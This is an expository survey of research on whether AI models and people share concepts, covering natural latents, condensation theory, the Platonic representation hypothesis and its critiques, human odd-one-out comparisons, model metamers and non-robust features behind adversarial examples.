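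With the roles reversed, if one of the model's latents is natural, a person's latents determine it, provided that the person's latents fully explain the link between the observables. Often they don't. For example, people once blamed bad air when a disease struck neighbouring houses. The strain of the germ was close to a natural latent, because a sample from either patient would have identified it, but nobody could have worked out the strain from the state of the air. People needed a new concept, which they later learned.

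The requirement that both agents make the same predictions is also a problem when the model is superhuman, because a model that predicts better than people makes different predictions. The agents only have to agree in their predictions about the two observables, so the theorem can still apply where people already predict as well as the model. Elsewhere, a person could copy the model's forecasts but would still need latents that explain them. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the concepts that let a model predict better than people.

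Even where it holds, one variable can be a function of another and still be hard to compute from it. Lang and colleagues make this point with one-way permutations, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Similarly, the product of two 500-digit primes determines both primes, but no known method could recover them on existing computers in a lifetime. A model's latents could determine a human concept in the same way, and nobody inspecting the model would ever find it. Wentworth accepted this criticism of his earlier results. The 2025 theorems don't answer it, because they still concern only what information is present, not how hard it is to extract.

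### Condensation

A natural latent is a single quantity shared by all the observables under discussion, but real observers need many concepts, each relevant to only some things. Sam Eisenstat's condensation theory, published in 2025, deals with all of these concepts at once.

In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the idea with an analogy to an information desk. The clerks keep their information in notebooks and tag each notebook with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The clerks want to organise the notebooks so that they carry as little as possible, whatever the visitor asks. Ordinary compression minimises the total amount of text, but it can mix the information together so thoroughly that a clerk would have to fetch all of it to answer any question.

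*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through a small example. A coin flip picks a topic, either animals or tools. Three more flips then pick three words, each "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The example contains four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word.

The simplest scheme stores each word separately, at two bits per word. Answering a question about the first two words then means reading four bits. Those words contain only three bits between them, but the topic is stored twice. A better scheme stores the topic once, tagged with all three words, and stores each choice of word under its own tag. The same question then requires reading only three bits, and every other question also requires only the minimum. Tagging the topic with only the second and third words would mean storing another copy for the first word,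 and the question would require four bits again.

Eisenstat's main theorem is that any two schemes that come close to the minimum for every question must file roughly the same information under roughly the same tags. Kirchner explains that the match is cumulative. The two schemes must agree on the information filed under a given set of words together with everything filed under larger sets that include it, but they can divide that information differently between the levels. *Concepts, information, and objectivity* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes the result as approximate uniqueness, because each collection of latents translates approximately into the other.

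Natural latents are a special case of condensation. In Kirchner's example, the topic is a natural latent because you can infer it from any one of the words, and the words are independent once you know it. Condensation also allows a concept that concerns only the first two words, and details specific to a single word.

The theory of natural latents requires only Alice's concept to be natural, and Bob can use any latent that mediates, however untidy. Condensation requires both agents to be well organised, but the translation then works in both directions and covers all their latents. That would rule out alien abstractions between two such agents, at least as far as information goes. But this is a demanding requirement for a trained network, because training rewards good predictions rather than well-organised information.

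Good schemes don't always exist either, as the two towns again show. If the clerk stores each town's weather separately, a question about both takes 2 bits, 0.53 more than the minimum of 1.47. If the clerk puts the first town's weather in a shared notebook, a question about the second town alone takes 1.47 bits, 0.47 more than the minimum of 1.

Even good schemes may not match concept for concept. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat expects a one-to-one match only if the latents are well separated, meaning that no two of them concern nearly the same set of observations. Otherwise, a few latents in one scheme together determine each latent in the other. His example is a random walk, in which a point moves one step left or right at each tick. One person might summarise the walk by the point's position at noon, and another by its positions at 11:55 and 12:04. The second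 person's positions give a good estimate of the noon position, although neither equals it. Someone who looked in a model for a single counterpart to each human concept could miss a concept that the model spreads over several latents.

Kirchner tried the theory on small language models by scoring several ways of extracting features from them. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, a sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. On another task, where the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared first, an older method that looks for the directions of greatest variation did better. The autoencoder had split the concept into separate features for individual words. These trials show that people can compute the score and it ranks methods sensibly. Kirchner notes that they did not test whether two good schemes agree, which is the question that matters for alien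 abstractions.

### Senses and goals

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a forum post, argues that learners share concepts almost entirely because the learners themselves are alike. A robot with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", however long it explores. Goals also matter, as in a game where a player flips one square at a time on a six-by-six board of black and white squares. A player who scores for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half will find "top half" a useful concept, while one who scores for a white border around a black centre will think in terms of "border" and "centre". The post suggests that if defenders of the hypothesis require similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, they are left with little more than the claim that identical learners learn identical concepts.

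In a reply in the comments, Wentworth agrees that learners need mostly the same environment, but not that they need the same senses. People can't see infrared or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. He says it would count against the hypothesis if capable general-purpose learners with different goals failed to converge. He expects them to converge because reasoning correctly without a lot of computation requires natural abstractions. A learner could avoid them by simulating the world in full detail, which takes a lot of computation, or by using bad abstractions, which leads to mistakes.

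This answer works well for differences in senses, at least for learners that can build instruments, but it is less convincing for differences in goals. The board game starts from a random arrangement, so no square carries information about any other, and there is nothing for a natural latent to capture. The concept "top half" comes entirely from the scoring rule. Some human concepts also depend on goals. A weed is a plant that somebody doesn't want, so botany alone can't identify which plants are weeds. Another commenter points out that if both players shared a board, each would need the other's concepts to predict its moves. A capable AI that deals with people therefore has a reason to learn "weed". People have the same reason to learn an AI's goal-based concepts, but they may find it much harder. According to the post, it took years of study to understand the dances honeybees use to tell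 each other where to find food.

### Choosing the observables

Both theories start from observables that the agents already share. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) gives the readings of scientific instruments as an example, and describes the aim as showing that agents who agree on these will also share many abstract concepts. But whether the agents must share a concept can depend on what someone chooses to count as one observable.

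Lang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two particles. In a version of their example, two beads sit on a wire, both near the left end or both near the right, and each jiggles a little on its own. If the observables are the two positions, "left or right" is a natural latent, because either position reveals it and it accounts for all the information they share. But the midpoint and the gap between the beads describe them equally well, and physicists use both kinds of description. The gap is independent of the midpoint, so these observables share no information and the only natural latent is a constant.

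Wentworth replies that physical influences are local, so learners strongly prefer to divide the world into neighbouring patches of space and time. Nobody's senses combine five distant patches into a single reading. One reviewer was not convinced, because a centre of mass combines many distant particles and is still a reasonable quantity to use.

Locality probably determines the right observables for everyday objects such as gears and trees. It helps less with text, where the meaning of a passage can depend on words that are far apart. Kirchner used positions in the text as observables: the first word of each passage was one observable, the second another, and so on. On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. Kirchner attributes this to the choice of positions and suggests that grammatical units might work better. The right observables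 for a language model are therefore still unknown, and without them we can't use either theory to work out which concepts people and the model must share.

### From existence to use

In 2023 Lang and colleagues listed several other gaps in the theory. Most theorems then concerned infinite limits, such as the information that survives over an unlimited distance. Such limits are a poor guide to ordinary concepts, since the speed of a gear matters across a workshop but not in another galaxy. The 2025 theorems largely fix this because their error bounds apply to finite systems. Another gap was that nobody had proved that natural abstractions are separate items. Condensation now gives conditions under which a whole collection of them is approximately unique.

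The most important remaining gap is that no theorem shows that training leads a network to use natural latents, even where they exist. Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons to expect that it does. A learner that has to pass its information through a narrow channel benefits from using the smallest mediator, which is the natural latent. A learner that has to cope with missing inputs benefits from using facts that it can recover from whichever inputs remain.

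The first reason weakens as models grow, because larger models have room to keep more than the minimum, as in the resource argument. The second is a reason for a model to include natural latents, but not to leave anything else out. Both are therefore better grounds for expecting capable models to contain many human concepts than for expecting them to contain only human concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's evidence for convergence is empirical. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and they cite the work behind the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different models come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways.

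## Measured similarity between the representations of different models

The best-known evidence that different learners arrive at the same concepts comes from comparing trained models. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either should come to represent that world.

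If this is right, a capable model's representations depend mostly on the world and only a little on the model. That would support the natural abstraction hypothesis, although the claim is about whole representations, not particular concepts.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a single task, so models trained on more tasks have fewer ways to differ. If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to be able to express it. Finally, networks tend to find simple solutions, which should stop a large network from using its spare capacity for idiosyncratic representations. The resource argument implies the opposite, that learners with spare capacity will keep distinctions that others discard.

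They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. With enough data, the similarity such a network assigns to observations $a$ and $b$ is, up to a constant,

$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. If snow and skis each appear in 1% of scenes, and both appear in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance. If every caption records everything in its photograph and vice versa, photographs and captions give the same figure, so both kinds of network learn the same similarities. But real captions leave out a great deal, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example that Huh and colleagues credit to a reviewer.

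### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers can compare two models by checking which items have similar activations within each model. They can't compare the activations neuron by neuron, because the seventh neuron in one model need not correspond to the seventh in the other.

Take a pool of six captioned photographs, and look at each one's two nearest neighbours. One photograph shows a red sports car on a beach. A vision model places it closest to photographs of a red van on a beach and a blue sports car. A language model, which receives only the captions, places its caption closest to those for the blue sports car and a motor race. The models agree on one neighbour out of two, so this item scores 0.5. The overall score is the average over all $n$ items:

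$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the sets of the $k$ items nearest to item $i$ in the two models. Unrelated models would score about $k/(n-1)$ by chance. That is 0.4 in the pool of six, so a score of 0.5 would be very weak evidence that the models are similar.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image and its caption, they measured how many of the ten nearest neighbours in the vision model were also among the ten nearest in the language model. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models. The highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, about 16 times chance, so even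 the most similar pair shared fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between this score and 1 is noise or real disagreement.

### How size inflates similarity

Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), use more information. CKA compares the models' tables of similarities between every pair of items, and larger models get higher CKA scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that such scores can rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common.

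One reason is width, the number of dimensions in a layer. When a layer has far more dimensions than there are items, randomly placed items are all about equally far apart, so two unrelated tables of similarities look alike. The other is depth. Researchers don't know in advance which layers correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing two 12-layer models gives 144 chances of a lucky match, and comparing two 48-layer models gives 2,304.

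Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They pair each image with a random caption, recompute the best match over all layers, and repeat this many times to find a threshold that random pairings rarely exceed. They then rescale the real score so that this threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1. If the real score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the corrected score is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17.

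This correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 across 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation for the shared-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that different models' representations increasingly match in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

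Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the negative half of this conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*. The correction sets its threshold by the layers that match best by chance, which may not be the layers that really correspond. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict this drop from each language model's own features, without comparing them to a vision model's. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the language model, the corrected CKA trend kept its original direction. It is therefore still unclear whether models are converging in their overall geometry.

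### Larger pools

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1% of the pool, which isn't very near. If the pool contains only one other car, both models will probably pick it as a neighbour of the red sports car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a large pool, the vision model may instead pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption that names the same make of car. Both choices are sensible, but the models no longer agree.

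Koepke and colleagues enlarged the pool from 1,024 items to 15 million. The shared-neighbour score between a language model and a vision model trained only on images fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which means the two models shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. This is still far above the score expected by chance, which is less than one in a million.

Shi, Han and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to crowding, because even a slight difference between two models can reorder the nearest items in a crowded pool. But when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the pool in the same way for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models, those pairs still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Vision and language models therefore differ by more than crowding can explain. Their score held steady when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the pool, at the nearest 1%, so the difference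 is mainly in fine distinctions.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but not fine structure, though their second experiment supports this less clearly. It used photographs in 1,000 labelled classes, with captions of up to 500 words, to test whether models rank pairs of photographs by similarity in the same order. Over all pairs, agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. For pairs within a single class, where the distinctions are finest, it was 77–85%. Agreement was about as close on the average positions of whole classes, where vision and language models scored 0.79 and the least similar vision models scored 0.94.

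Longer captions helped only up to 100–250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't explain the whole gap. The trend towards convergence also weakened in newer language models. Those with better scores on reasoning tests were no longer more similar to the vision model, although those that were better at predicting text still were to some extent.

Two models can get a low similarity score because they give different weight to pose and make, which are both ordinary human concepts, so this doesn't suggest that either model has alien abstractions.

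### Structure and distance

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. The shared-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper separates the two with a global measure that ignores exact distances. It connects all the items in each model by the shortest possible network without loops, then counts the links that both models' networks contain.

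On this measure, too, larger models agreed more, even after correction by shuffling. You and colleagues then gave less credit to a shared link if its length differed between the models. At one strict setting, a link lost nearly two-thirds of its credit for a 1% difference, and only about 6% of the original agreement remained. Stricter scoring always lowers the total, so this drop means little by itself. The increase in agreement with model size also flattened, which is more important. They conclude that models converge on which items are related but much less on the distances between them.

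It is less clear that the new measure is global. Shi, Han and colleagues prove that the shortest network always links every item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the links that the models shared, so the measure mostly repeats the shared-neighbour score calculated with one neighbour.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can test the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters say which differences they will ignore. If they ignore every difference that a linear transformation can remove, nearly any two models can match on a small enough sample. Models with different widths and training objectives generally won't match under a stricter standard that requires identical distances.

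### Untrained models

Similarity between trained models is evidence of shared concepts only if the similarity comes from training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, then repeated the comparison with untrained versions with random weights. The untrained models were more alike. Their average CKA was 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models, and they shared 59% of their five nearest neighbours, compared with 44%.

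Usama and Chang attribute this to the models' design. Language models are nearly all transformers, which combine information from different words in much the same way even before training. Untrained models really do agree about which problems resemble each other, perhaps because those problems have similar wording, so shuffling can't correct for this. The difficulty is probably smaller in comparisons between images and captions, which share no surface details.

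They also found that trained models were more alike on problems most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems most of them got right (0.830), though the pattern reversed for mathematics. If models became similar by representing reality correctly, one would expect them to be more alike on the problems they got right.

However, another measure shows almost no similarity between untrained models. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares the directions between items, such as the direction from "cat" to "dog". After standardising each model's representations, the researchers used one set of items to find the rotation that best lined up two models, then tested that rotation on other items. A score of 1 means the directions match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average was 0.91 for pairs of language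 models, 0.73 for pairs of vision models and 0.49 for mixed pairs. Untrained networks scored near zero, so this agreement must come from training.

These scores are for the average positions of categories that people have already named, so the test couldn't have found an unnamed category. Shang and colleagues also found that part of each model's representations doesn't line up with those of other models, which they interpret as the model's own specialities, such as sensitivity to fine visual detail. This part is probably the best place to start looking for alien abstractions, though people may still easily understand a distinction that only one model makes.

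### Translation without paired examples

Some of the strongest evidence for convergence comes from translating between models' representations. Many search systems use a model that turns each passage of text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated one model's embeddings into another's without seeing any passage embedded by both models. This is like matching two unlabelled maps of the same islands by their coastlines.

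They trained a translator on a million embeddings from each model, all of different passages. They also trained a second network to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and trained the translator to produce embeddings that the second network would classify as genuine. Because this alone could produce realistic embeddings of the wrong passages, they also trained the translator to recover the original embedding after translating it to the other model's embedding space and back, and to keep the embeddings of similar passages similar.

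The researchers tested the translator by translating the embedding of a new passage and searching for the closest match among 8,192 genuine embeddings from the other model. For pairs of text models, the closest match came from the same passage 82–100% of the time. Searching with untranslated embeddings did no better than chance when the two models were built on different base networks.

This is hard to explain unless the models share a good deal of geometry. But the method worked much less well further from its training data. On medical records, all but one pair of models scored 60% or less, and some scored 1%. The exception was a pair whose embeddings already matched on ordinary text without translation. With CLIP, a model trained on images and text, scores ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

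They claim only that models with the same objective and the same kind of data have representations similar enough in geometry that one model's can be translated into another's. That fits the results of Koepke and colleagues, who also found much more agreement between models of the same kind than between vision and language models.

### From agreement to concepts

All these scores are averages, so they can hide a concept that only one model has. Two models would still score 0.99 if they shared all their neighbours on 1,014 of 1,024 items and none on the other ten, because one of them used an alien abstraction to place those ten.

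Models can also share a concept that people lack. Two image classifiers might agree partly because both rely on the imperceptible features that Ilyas and colleagues found. Agreement also doesn't establish what a shared feature means. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state occurs for dogs and also for horses in poor light, it might mean "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or it might mean "dog or badly lit horse" and always be right. Even a perfect match between two models might not show which meaning is right. Landau and Keren suggest studying what the rest of the network does with the state.

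Another explanation for the agreement is that the models learned from similar material. People wrote most of the text, took most of the photographs and chose what to describe. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models and text embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. Their results suggest that the noise in a word's representation shrinks with the square root of its frequency, so a word that appears four times as often has half the noise. If so, models should agree least about things people seldom write about. The models could also have inherited human categories from the text, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence of what a learner would find without it. Comparisons with human judgments are needed to tell whether the models also agree with people.

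The evidence is weakest for models beyond human level. Usama and Chang's best model answered only 80% of their problems correctly, and some of those problems were school arithmetic. Huh and colleagues warn that researchers often try to make models resemble people, which could produce convergence that other kinds of intelligence wouldn't share. They also limit their argument to systems that do many tasks well, and say a specialized system, such as one that predicts protein structures, might do better with its own shortcuts.

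A more informative test would compare two self-taught Go programs as strong as AlphaGo Zero but with different designs. If the programs shared concepts that the best human players lack, they would have converged on alien abstractions.

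## Measured agreement and disagreement between models and people

Nobody can record every neuron in a living brain, so most studies that compare models with people give both the same task and compare their answers.

### The odd-one-out task

In this task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Nobody tells them which kind of similarity counts, so their choices reveal which properties they rely on. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object sets the context for comparing the other two. Tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, because both are food. If the third object is wine, milk may go with wine instead.

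Psychologists have collected 4.7 million of these judgments from 12,340 people, about 1,854 everyday objects. That covers only 0.44% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, so they fit a statistical model to fill in the rest. It gives each object a list of scores, none below zero, on a few dozen dimensions. The similarity $s_{ij}$ of two objects is the sum of the products of their scores, and the probability that people pick object $k$ as the odd one out is

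$$P(k) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}$$

Suppose the dimensions are "food" and "drink". Tomato scores 1.5 and 0, milk and wine each score 1 and 1.5, and table scores 0 on both. Given tomato, milk and table, the formula predicts a 69% chance that people pick table as the odd one out. If wine replaces table, it predicts a 74% chance that they pick tomato.

The fitting procedure produces dimensions without labels. People then name each one by looking at the objects that score highest on it, much as they label the features of a sparse autoencoder.

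### Object concepts in language models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, asked two models, now several generations old, the same 4.7 million questions. GPT-3.5 received a short description of each object, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. The researchers then fitted 66 dimensions to each model's choices, the same number that earlier work found for people.

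Many of the models' dimensions matched a human one, with 42 of Gemini's and 31 of GPT-3.5's correlating above 0.4. This is a lenient threshold, since two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. People had dimensions for white, red and black, while GPT-3.5 had none for colour or shape. The models had narrower categories than people did, such as headwear, livestock and frozen treats. People have these concepts too, but rely on them less in this task.

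Human experts found 57 of Gemini's dimensions, 60 of GPT-3.5's, and 62 of those fitted to people's own choices easy to interpret. Gemini's nine difficult dimensions are weak evidence of alien abstractions, because four of the human dimensions were difficult too.

The choices that the dimensions don't explain could reflect stranger concepts. The human dimensions predicted 64% of people's choices on new triplets, close to the ceiling of 67% set by how consistently people answer. Gemini's dimensions predicted 63% of its choices, but the ceiling for Gemini was 74%. Its choices therefore follow some pattern that the 66 dimensions miss, though that pattern could be as simple as a preference for the picture on the left.

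A model's answers may also resemble people's judgments more closely than its internal representations do. Du and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL, a model whose activations they could read. Object similarities inferred from its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, but those computed from its activations correlated at only 0.42. The two correlations were nearly equal for the language model Llama 3.1, at 0.51 and 0.49. A model's answers can also imply different relations between concepts depending on the question. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated how 30 concepts relate, once from lists of their features and once from triplet choices. The two estimates were consistent for people but not for the language models of the time.

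### Size, training and human judgments

Larger models should eventually agree less with people if capable models outgrow human concepts, and more if all learners converge. So far, size has made little difference. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, gave a similar task to 77 models with between 100 million and 42 billion parameters. Size had limited influence on how well the models matched people, but models with extra training in following instructions matched them better. Some of this benefit may come from understanding the question, because a model without that training often continues the text instead of answering.

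This is less of a problem for vision models, because researchers can calculate a model's choices from its activations. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that a model's size and design had almost no effect on its agreement with people, while its training data and training task mattered much more.

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) later trained vision models to match human judgments. They started with a large vision model and fitted a linear transformation of its representations to the human odd-one-out choices. The resulting "teacher" model predicted 61.7% of new human choices, against a ceiling of 66.7%. The researchers used it to pick the odd one out in a huge number of new triplets of photographs, then trained other vision models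 to reproduce its choices.

They tested the results on new human judgments at three levels of difficulty. Random guessing would score 33%.

| The three photographs | Models before training | Models after training | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

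The models can beat the agreement between people because their target is the majority's choice, which individuals often depart from.

Before the extra training, the models were worst at broad relations. One placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar textures, colours or backgrounds, but after the training it placed them near other animals. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better vision models had before the extra training, so this weakness is not limited to models that take only images as input.

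The teacher's success shows that the model's representations already contained most of what people use in this task, because a linear transformation can only reweight and mix what is there. The model had given more weight to other things. The extra training also helped the models with ordinary tasks, such as learning a new category from a single example, where accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests. Human categories therefore seem to be useful in their own right, as the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests, but standard training doesn't reliably lead a network to organise its representations around them.

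### Comparisons with brains

Another approach compares a model's activations with brain scans. A volunteer listens to a story in a scanner, and researchers run a language model on the same words. They fit a linear formula that predicts the activity at each point in the brain from the model's activations, then test it on passages left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and measured activity is the model's brain score.

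López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies, most of which used this method. They conclude that larger and more capable models generally match the brain better, as the Platonic representation hypothesis predicts. But larger models also have more activations to put in the formula, which can improve its predictions whatever the model has learned. When researchers in one of the reviewed studies corrected for this using untrained models of the same size, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. In another study, models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, scored nearly as high as models trained on billions.

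A high brain score can't rule out alien abstractions, because it only measures how well a model's activations predict the brain's activity. The formula used for the prediction can give zero weight to any activation that doesn't help, so a model could have thousands of features with no human counterpart and still get a top score.

### Similar categories with different insides

Some researchers look for differences that a single score would hide. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) applied the odd-one-out method to VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. They calculated its choices on 20 million triplets and found 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.55. People relied mainly on what objects are, such as food or tools, while the network relied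 much more than people did on how objects look. GPT-3.5 had more dimensions about meaning than people have, so the direction of the difference depends on the training.

One of VGG-16's dimensions appeared to mean "animal". The researchers checked such dimensions by highlighting the parts of each photograph that mattered and by generating new images that scored as high as possible. Both checks supported the labels. The researchers then compared the "animal" dimension with its human counterpart across all the photographs. Some animals scored very low on the network's version, while cages and wire mesh scored high, perhaps because zoo animals are often behind them. Someone who looked only at the top examples would have missed that the label was wrong for many less typical images.

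Language models also seem to form human-like categories but arrange the members of each category differently than people do. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 40 language models with results from classic psychology experiments on 1,049 items in 34 categories. The researchers grouped the items by the similarity of the models' representations, then measured the overlap with human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60, higher than some models a hundred times its size.

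People also rate some members of a category as more typical than others. For example, they rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. For most models, these ratings correlated only weakly (below 0.2) with the similarity between the representations of an item and its category, such as "robin" and "bird". This test is narrow because a model might encode typicality in some other way.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress their categories more efficiently than people do. Their score adds two quantities: how much a category reveals about which item it contains, and how widely its members are spread. A lower score means more efficient compression, and the models' groups always scored lower than human categories. But the procedure that formed those groups minimizes the spread, so part of their advantage comes from the procedure itself. The result is weak evidence against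 the resource argument, which predicts that models will keep more distinctions than people.

Some disagreement also seems to arise because models lack parts of human concepts, rather than because they have something extra. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those of language models. The models matched people well on qualities such as emotion, but poorly on qualities tied to the senses and movement. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), linked GPT-4's better results to its training on images, which seemed to help even with touch.

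### Images that only a network recognises

Metamers are physically different inputs that have the same effect on the person or network responding to them. For example, a yellow on a screen can look identical to the yellow of a lemon, although the light from the two is different. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They recorded a network's activations at one layer for an image, such as a photograph of a dog, then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activations. Every later layer then matched too, so the network also classified the adjusted noise as a dog.

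A network's metamers are inputs generated to produce nearly the same activations in one of its layers as a natural image or sound. If the network ignored only what people ignore, people would recognise a dog in the metamer of a dog picture. People did recognise metamers made from early layers. For the last layers of ten standard vision networks, however, they chose the right category out of 16 barely more often than chance, and many of the images looked like noise. The results were similar for networks that recognise spoken words and for vision networks trained without labels. A network's brain score, which measures how well it predicts brain responses, was a poor guide to how recognisable its metamers were.

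This shows what a network fails to distinguish, which is different from showing that it has a concept people lack. The network's "dog" includes all the dogs people would include, plus a vast number of noisy images that no camera will ever take. On natural photographs, the network's concept and the human one could match almost perfectly.

Other networks usually failed to recognise these metamers too. If the first network had learned a real property of dogs that people overlook, other networks trained on the same photographs should often have learned it as well, so the metamers are mostly evidence of quirks of individual networks. Feather and colleagues reduced these quirks by training networks on images altered to fool them, but people still recognised the resulting metamers less well than natural photographs.

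### Useful patterns that people cannot see

The best evidence that networks use real patterns people don't see comes from adversarial examples, which are images that classifiers get wrong after changes too small for people to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued that many of these changes alter patterns that help predict the category, rather than exploiting flaws in the classifier.

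They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label. As Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, sets out, it is robustly useful only if the correlation survives the worst small change an adversary could make:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ is +1 or −1 for the two possible labels, $f(x)$ is the feature's value, and $\delta$ is a change no larger than $\epsilon$. A non-robust feature is useful for predicting $y$ from the original image, but stops being useful when someone adds a $\delta$ chosen to disrupt it.

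Suppose that in photographs of cats, each of 10,000 pixels is brighter than average by 1% of its normal variation, and in photographs of dogs it is darker by the same amount. Nobody could see this difference in a single pixel, but if the pixels vary independently, adding up all 10,000 identifies the animal 84% of the time. An adversary who shifts each pixel by 2% of its normal variation can reverse the pattern and reduce the accuracy to 16%.

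To test whether real classifiers rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They made imperceptible changes to each training photograph until the classifier assigned it to a different category, and relabelled it with that category. A photograph that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on these photographs and tested it on unaltered ones with the correct labels.

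The training labels would look like nonsense to a person, but the new network still classified 63% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% by chance and 95% after normal training. It could only have learned to do this from patterns in the changes, and those patterns must also occur in real photographs.

A second version chose the new labels by a fixed rule, so that every dog was labeled a frog, every frog a horse, and so on. A network that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs frogs and get almost everything wrong, but the new network got 44% right.

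The second version matters because the changes in the first might include faint traces of ordinary visible features, such as a hint of a cat's ear, as Goh (2019) suggested in *Robust Feature Leakage*. He estimated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in an experiment with random labels. He found no evidence of them in the version with the fixed rule, where visible features mostly point to the wrong answer.

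Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples are flaws. He constructed changes that fool one classifier but not others, and a new network trained on them learns nothing about real categories. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples are flaws and others come from useful patterns. Their original argument requires only that some be of the second kind, so Nakkiran's result doesn't contradict it.

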